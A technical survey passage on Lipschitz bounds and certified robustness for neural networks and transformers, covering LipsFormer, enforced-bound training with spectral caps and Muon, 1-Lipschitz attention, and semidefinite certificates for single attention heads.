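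Cosine and sine activations had the lowest loss at seven of the ten bounds. Convex potential layers (CPL) had the lowest loss at the three tightest, where the new method came fourth, fourth and second. This is a weakness, because tight bounds matter most for certification. The ReLU column separates the effect of the penalty from that of the activation function. With a penalised product bound, plain ReLU networks had lower loss than all four special layers at the three loosest bounds, but at a bound of 10 their loss was about ten times that of CPL.

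The differences had little practical effect. Every method reached a test accuracy between 98.05% and 98.79% at every bound, and losses as small as 10⁻⁸ show that the networks fitted the training set almost perfectly. Kuang and colleagues do not report certified accuracy. For the penalised methods, the loss is averaged over only the training steps at which the network met its bound. One of the final cosine-and-sine networks exceeded its target by 0.23%.

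The second test used autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it, with a Lipschitz bound of at most 1. Principal component analysis, the best linear method, is the natural baseline because its projection has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. With 8 to 128 numbers per image, the cosine-and-sine network's reconstruction error was 12% to 24% lower than that of principal component analysis. The other neural methods beat the baseline only at the larger sizes, by less than 1%, and several did worse.

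Two details weaken this result. First, the bound of 1 applies to a measure of length that each network learns along with its weights, and nothing limits how far that measure departs from Euclidean length. The methods therefore all have a bound of 1, but in different units. Second, the measurements do not show that the product bound became tight. Kuang and colleagues searched for pairs of images with the largest ratio of output distance to input distance. The largest ratios they found were 0.52 to 0.76, while the certified bounds were 0.97 to 0.99. The bound could thus be up to 1.9 times too high, though the search may have missed pairs with larger ratios. For the Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL networks, the ratios were only 0.09 to 0.51.

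All of this evidence comes from a single easy dataset, small networks and one random starting point per setting. There is larger-scale evidence for the penalty, though not for the new activation function. Hu and colleagues list a network with 83 million parameters that uses a penalty on its Lipschitz bound instead of special layers. Trained on CIFAR-10 with generated images, its certified accuracy was 78.1% at radius 0.14, compared with 76.8% for an SLL network of the same size and 77.7% for one with orthogonal layers.

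## Lipschitz bounds for whole transformers, from 2023

A transformer alternates attention layers with MLPs, feed-forward networks that process each token separately. It has a residual connection around each layer and normalisation steps in between. Combining the bounds of the parts into a bound on the whole model requires a finite Lipschitz constant for every part, and dot-product attention has none.

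Layer normalisation causes a similar problem. It subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. The token (5.01, 5, 4.99) becomes (1.22, 0, -1.22), and (5, 5.01, 4.99) becomes (0, 1.22, -1.22). The inputs are 0.014 apart and the outputs are 1.73 apart, a factor of 122. If the differences between coordinates are ten times smaller, the factor is ten times larger.

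Residual connections do have finite constants, but the bound can double at every block.

### LipsFormer's substitutes

In *LipsFormer*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced all of these parts to make image transformers train stably without warmup, the usual practice of starting with a very low learning rate.

| Standard part | Substitute | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the spread | D/(D - 1) for tokens with D coordinates |
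| Dot-product attention | Cosine attention, which first scales queries, keys and values to about length 1 | finite, but the bound grows with the square of the number of tokens |
| Residual connection x + f(x) | x + αf(x), with a small trainable α | at most 1 + α times the constant of f |
| Random starting weights | The same weights divided by their spectral norm | 1 when training starts |

With M residual blocks and α = 1/M, the bound for the whole network is (1 + κ/M)^M, where κ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any f. The bound is at most e^κ at any depth. For ten blocks with κ = 1, it is 2.59, compared with 1,024 when α = 1.

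But κ is far from 1 for cosine attention. The method divides each query by √(‖q‖² + ε), where ε is a small constant, and multiplies the scores by a sharpness τ. For 100 tokens, weight matrices of norm 1, τ = 12 and ε = 0.000001, the theorem gives a κ of about 240 million, so the bound for 24 blocks is about 10¹⁶⁸. The theorem also describes only the start of training, because nothing limits the weights or α afterwards. Even at the start, the experiments did not follow it exactly. The smallest model has at least 25 residual blocks, so α should be 0.04 or less, but Qi and colleagues tested values from 0.1 to 0.4. Accuracy was best at 0.2, and training diverged at 0.4.

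The evidence for stable training is better. The smallest model reached 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet without warmup, compared with 82.7% for CSwin, the transformer it was based on. In shorter runs without warmup, the full design reached 81.6%, and L2 attention, the earlier Lipschitz alternative, reached 81.3%. Restoring layer normalisation stopped training from converging, and restoring dot-product attention made it diverge.

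### The missing ε

The constant ε keeps cosine attention Lipschitz. For a single number x, the scaling is x/√(x² + ε), whose slope at zero is 1/√ε, or 1,000 when ε = 0.000001. If ε were 0, the function would jump from -1 to 1 at zero and have no Lipschitz constant.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, pointed out that the official LipsFormer code sets ε to 0, which may make a finite bound impossible. With ε at 0, the attention layer on its own has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs, because the scaled value vector jumps when its input passes through zero. LipsFormer's accuracy figures are unaffected, but its theorem does not cover a model trained with that code.

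They trained their own version with ε = 0.000001 on web text and computed a bound of about 10¹³⁰. That figure is probably too low, because the theorem's N is the number of tokens and they set it to 128, the number of coordinates per attention head. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, each attention layer's bound would be about 64 times larger, which would add more than 20 to the exponent over 12 layers.

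### Composing a bound through the blocks

Newhouse and colleagues wanted a Lipschitz bound that the user chooses before training and that holds throughout it. They measure a token by the root mean square of its coordinates, and a sequence by the largest of its tokens' values. They measure weight matrices with the corresponding operator norm, which for a square matrix is the ordinary spectral norm.

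Their residual connections take a weighted average, (1 - α)x + α·block(x), where α is 1 divided by the number of residual connections. If the bound before the connection is L and the block's own bound is B, the bound afterwards is

(1 - α) · L + α · L · B.

If B is 1, the bound does not grow with depth. With LipsFormer's x + αf(x), it would grow by a factor of 1 + α at each residual connection.

For attention, they divide the scores by the number of coordinates d instead of by √d. Suppose the queries, keys and values change by Δq, Δk and Δv. The averaged values move, which changes each output by at most ‖Δv‖, since an average of changes is never larger than the largest one. The weights shift too. The absolute changes in one token's weights add up to at most ‖Δq‖·‖k‖ + ‖q‖·‖Δk‖, and this shift changes the output by at most ‖v‖ times that sum. In total, the output changes by at most

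max(1, ‖v‖·‖q‖, ‖v‖·‖k‖) · (‖Δq‖ + ‖Δk‖ + ‖Δv‖).

If all inputs have size 1 or less, the factor is 1, whatever the number of tokens. Since queries, keys and values all change with the same input, the layer also multiplies its output by ⅓.

The model has no layer normalisation to reset the sizes, so the calculation must track them:

1. Start with token embeddings of size at most 1.
2. For each block, use the weight norms to bound how large its output tokens can be.
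3. Use these sizes in the attention formula to get B for each attention layer. For an MLP, B is the product of its two weight norms.
4. Combine the values of B with the residual formula.

The paper's MLP formula contains a small error. The activation function is GELU divided by its maximum slope, 1.13, so it already has Lipschitz constant 1, but the formula divides the MLP's bound by 1.13 again. With 12 MLPs and weight norms of 1, the correct bound is about 6% higher.

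### Capping the weights, and why Muon helps

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways to keep weight norms small. Weight decay shrinks all singular values in proportion, and a variant lowers only the largest. The other five aim for a fixed cap. Suppose the cap is 1 and a training step has raised a layer's singular values to 1.1, 1.05 and 0.5.

| Method | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.95, 0.45 |
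| Pushing all values towards 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Spectral hammer | 1, 1.05, 0.5 |
| Spectral hard cap | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| Spectral soft cap | 1, 0.97, 0.50 |

The hammer resets only the largest singular value, so the second largest can stay above the cap. The hard cap lowers every value above 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Computing it exactly takes a full singular value decomposition, which is slow, so the hard and soft caps both use approximations that need only matrix multiplications. The soft cap changes each singular value s to s′ = s - as³, then changes s′ to s′ + as′³. This lowers large values noticeably and barely changes small ones.

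The required strength a depends on how much a training step can raise the singular values. Muon, an optimiser that evens out the singular values of each update, keeps each update's spectral norm at or below the learning rate η. With a cap of 1 and η = 0.1, no singular value can exceed 1.1 after a step, and a ≈ 0.16 brings 1.1 back to 1. Newhouse and colleagues proved that a suitable strength always exists.

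With Muon, ordinary weight decay also puts a strict limit on spectral norms. A step with learning rate η and decay rate λ changes a norm w to at most w(1 - λη) + η, which is less than w whenever w exceeds 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a norm that starts below 10 never exceeds 10. AdamW, the more common optimiser, has no such guarantee because its updates can have any spectral norm. The hammer suits AdamW because these updates are concentrated in a few directions.

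In 2,400 training runs, on small image classifiers and on transformers trained on Shakespeare's text, Muon reached lower loss with smaller Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. On images, only spectral normalisation and the two caps came within one percentage point of the accuracy that Muon reached with ordinary weight decay, while the other methods came within four points. In one comparison, two classifiers had 45% accuracy on clean images. The one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, compared with 7,619 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. The first kept more of its accuracy under attack, although the test does not separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the cap.

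### Bounds from 10 to 10²⁶⁴

The Shakespeare transformers have about 2 million parameters. One with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character correctly 60% of the time. Its loss of 1.29 was lower than the 1.47 of a published baseline, which may not have been well tuned.

The larger models have 145 million parameters and were trained on web text. Their baseline is a version of GPT-2 that programmers have competed to make faster to train. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

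| Model | Bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer, ε = 0.000001 | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Norms capped at 1, normalisation | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Norms capped at 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Norms capped at 16, normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

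The last model needed four times as many training tokens to match the baseline. The same design diverged without weight caps, so the caps stabilise training.

The exponent of 264 comes mostly from step 2 of the calculation. An MLP whose matrices have norm 16 could multiply a token's size by 16 · 16/1.13 ≈ 227. After averaging with the residual connection, the bound on the size still rises about tenfold per MLP, and attention layers raise it further. The attention formula multiplies two such sizes in every layer. A rough calculation with all norms at 16 gives an exponent of about 270, and these growing sizes account for about 220 of it.

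A bound of 10²⁶⁴ certifies nothing in practice. With a margin of 10, the certified radius would be below 10⁻²⁶³, a change so small that a computer would round it away. The bound also doesn't show that the model is sensitive, because it is only an upper limit. The bound on activation sizes is very loose, since the proof allows tokens to grow by many orders of magnitude, while the largest activation over 393,000 tokens was 160. Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. But small activations do not imply a small Lipschitz constant, since a function like sin(1000x) never exceeds 1 but has a slope that reaches 1,000.

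The bound of 10 certifies little for text. It limits the root mean square of the changes in about 50,000 scores, one per possible next token, and a change concentrated in two scores can be much larger than that. By the margin formula, a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of about 0.003, while embeddings have size up to 1 and replacing a word can move its embedding by up to 2. In runs with spectral normalisation, the norms also exceeded their cap by around 10%, because the method used only two rounds of power iteration.

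### A 1-Lipschitz attention layer

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, avoid growth through the layers with an attention layer that works like a convex potential layer. The layer replaces the query x by

x - η · (the weighted average of the vectors Ay),

where y runs over the context tokens, A is a trained matrix and the weights are the softmax of the scores x·Ay. The average is the gradient of a convex function of x, so the layer takes one gradient descent step. It never moves two queries further apart if η is at most 2 divided by the largest ‖Ay‖².

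Suppose A = 1 and the context consists of the numbers 10 and -10. The limit on η is 2/100 = 0.02. The weighted average has slope 100 at x = 0, so the layer's slope there is 1 - 0.02 · 100 = -1.

The Lipschitz bound of 1 covers changes to the query while the context stays fixed. The Lipschitz constant for changes to the context is also finite if the tokens lie in a bounded region, but it depends on that region and on the depth. Furuya and colleagues proved that networks of such layers, with linear maps at both ends, can approximate any function that obeys the same two kinds of Lipschitz bound, for any number of tokens. The theorem does not limit the norms of those linear maps, and the paper includes no trained model.

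### Local bounds from the attention map

The bounds above use only weight norms and token sizes. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* bounds the Jacobian of an attention layer at a given input by also using the attention weights at that input:

‖V‖ · ( ‖P‖ + 2 · ‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · s ).

Here X is the matrix of tokens, P the matrix of attention weights, V the value matrix, and A the query and key matrices combined. The number s is the largest spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian over all rows of P. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in a row, that norm is at most p₁(1 - p₁ + p₂). The norm is ½ when two tokens share all the attention equally, close to 0 when one token gets nearly all of it, and 1/n when n tokens get equal weights. On a large image transformer, this bound was 3.5% too high on average, while the formula 2p₁(1 - p₁), which follows from row sums, was 85% too high.

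In the two-token example, all matrices equal 1 and the tokens are x and 10. At x = 1, nearly all the attention goes to the token at 10, and s is about 0.00025. The formula gives 1.46, and the true Jacobian norm is about 1.41. At x = 0, the first token splits its attention equally, so s is ½. The formula gives 101, while the true norm is 25.5. Castin and colleagues' bound that depends only on token size gives 520 at both points.

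The formula does not certify a radius by itself, because the norm can rise from 1.41 to 25.5 over a distance of 1. The paper notes that continuity gives a bound near each input but does not determine how fast that bound loosens with distance.

The paper turns s into a training penalty called JaSMin, which pushes attention towards equal weights or towards a single token. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong standard attack that does not certify robustness, from 2.1% to 3.6% when each pixel value could change by 2/255. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%.

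### Semidefinite certificates for one attention head

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, November 2026) applied semidefinite programming to dot-product attention. Its certificate covers one head with fixed weights. The user picks a direction in the head's output, such as one that favours one next word over another, and allows each input token to move within a small ball. The method returns an upper bound on the output along that direction.

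This is narrower than a Lipschitz bound because it concerns one direction and one set of inputs, whereas a local Lipschitz bound compares every pair of inputs in a region and covers every output direction. Lipschitz bounds for successive layers can also be multiplied together.

Attention is difficult to bound because a token affects both how much attention it gets and what the head reads from it. Suppose one token has score 0 and value 0, and another has score -z and value 2 + z, with z between -1 and 1. The second token's value is at most 3 (at z = 1) and its attention weight is at most 0.73 (at z = -1). Multiplying these maxima gives a bound of 2.19, but they occur at different z, and the actual output, (2 + z)/(e^z + 1), is never more than 1.

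When the query is fixed, as here, Ataei finds the exact maximum. The output exceeds a number λ only if the sum of e^score · (value - λ) over the tokens is positive, and each term can be maximised separately. At λ = 1, the fixed token contributes -1 and the other contributes at most 1, at z = 0. The largest possible sum is therefore 0, so the maximum output is exactly 1.

If the query can change too, each score contains a product of two unknowns. Ataei proved that finding the maximum is then NP-hard even with two tokens, if every coordinate varies within its own interval. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the maximum to within 1/200 of the output's range once the scores can move by slightly more than 1. He therefore uses a relaxation whose matrix has entries for the products of attention weights and token changes, which keeps the two linked. The constraint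 that a weight is at least e to the power of its logarithm is convex, so the program includes it exactly, and a straight line bounds the weight from above. The error shrinks with the square of the allowed change.

Ataei tested every attention head of GPT-2 small on five prompts and compared the results with those of CROWN, a fast method that bounds each operation above and below with linear functions. The table gives the median amount by which each bound exceeded the largest output found by search, as a share of the output's range.

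| Allowed change, share of token length | CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 9.8% |

The conic certificate was tighter in every case, but took a median of 22 seconds per head and prompt, compared with about 0.02 seconds for CROWN. Its running time grows with context length, reaching a median of 382 seconds for 13 tokens. Because a solver's answer can be slightly too low, Ataei recomputes a safe value from the solver's multipliers. In 230 of 60,154 cases in an early run, the raw answer was lower than an output that an actual input produced.

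The certificates cover only one attention head, and the allowed changes apply after layer normalisation. Extending them to more layers by bounding one operation at a time makes the bounds much looser. Inside layer normalisation, for example, a token change of length r adds at most r²/d to the variance beyond the linear term. Bounding each of GPT-2's 768 coordinates separately allows them all to change by r at once, which makes that term 767 times larger.

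### Certified accuracy of transformers

No method in this section gives a useful certificate for a full-size transformer. Brau and colleagues wrote in their October 2026 tutorial that, as far as they knew, no transformer had been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models, and that Lipschitz transformers were better suited to stable training than to certification. Ataei's certificates came a month later but cover only single heads.

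The networks with the best certified accuracy on images do not use attention. Hu and colleagues left it out of LipNeXt because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control", but kept other design choices from the transformer era. LipShiFT, an image model descended from transformers, also replaces attention with shifts.
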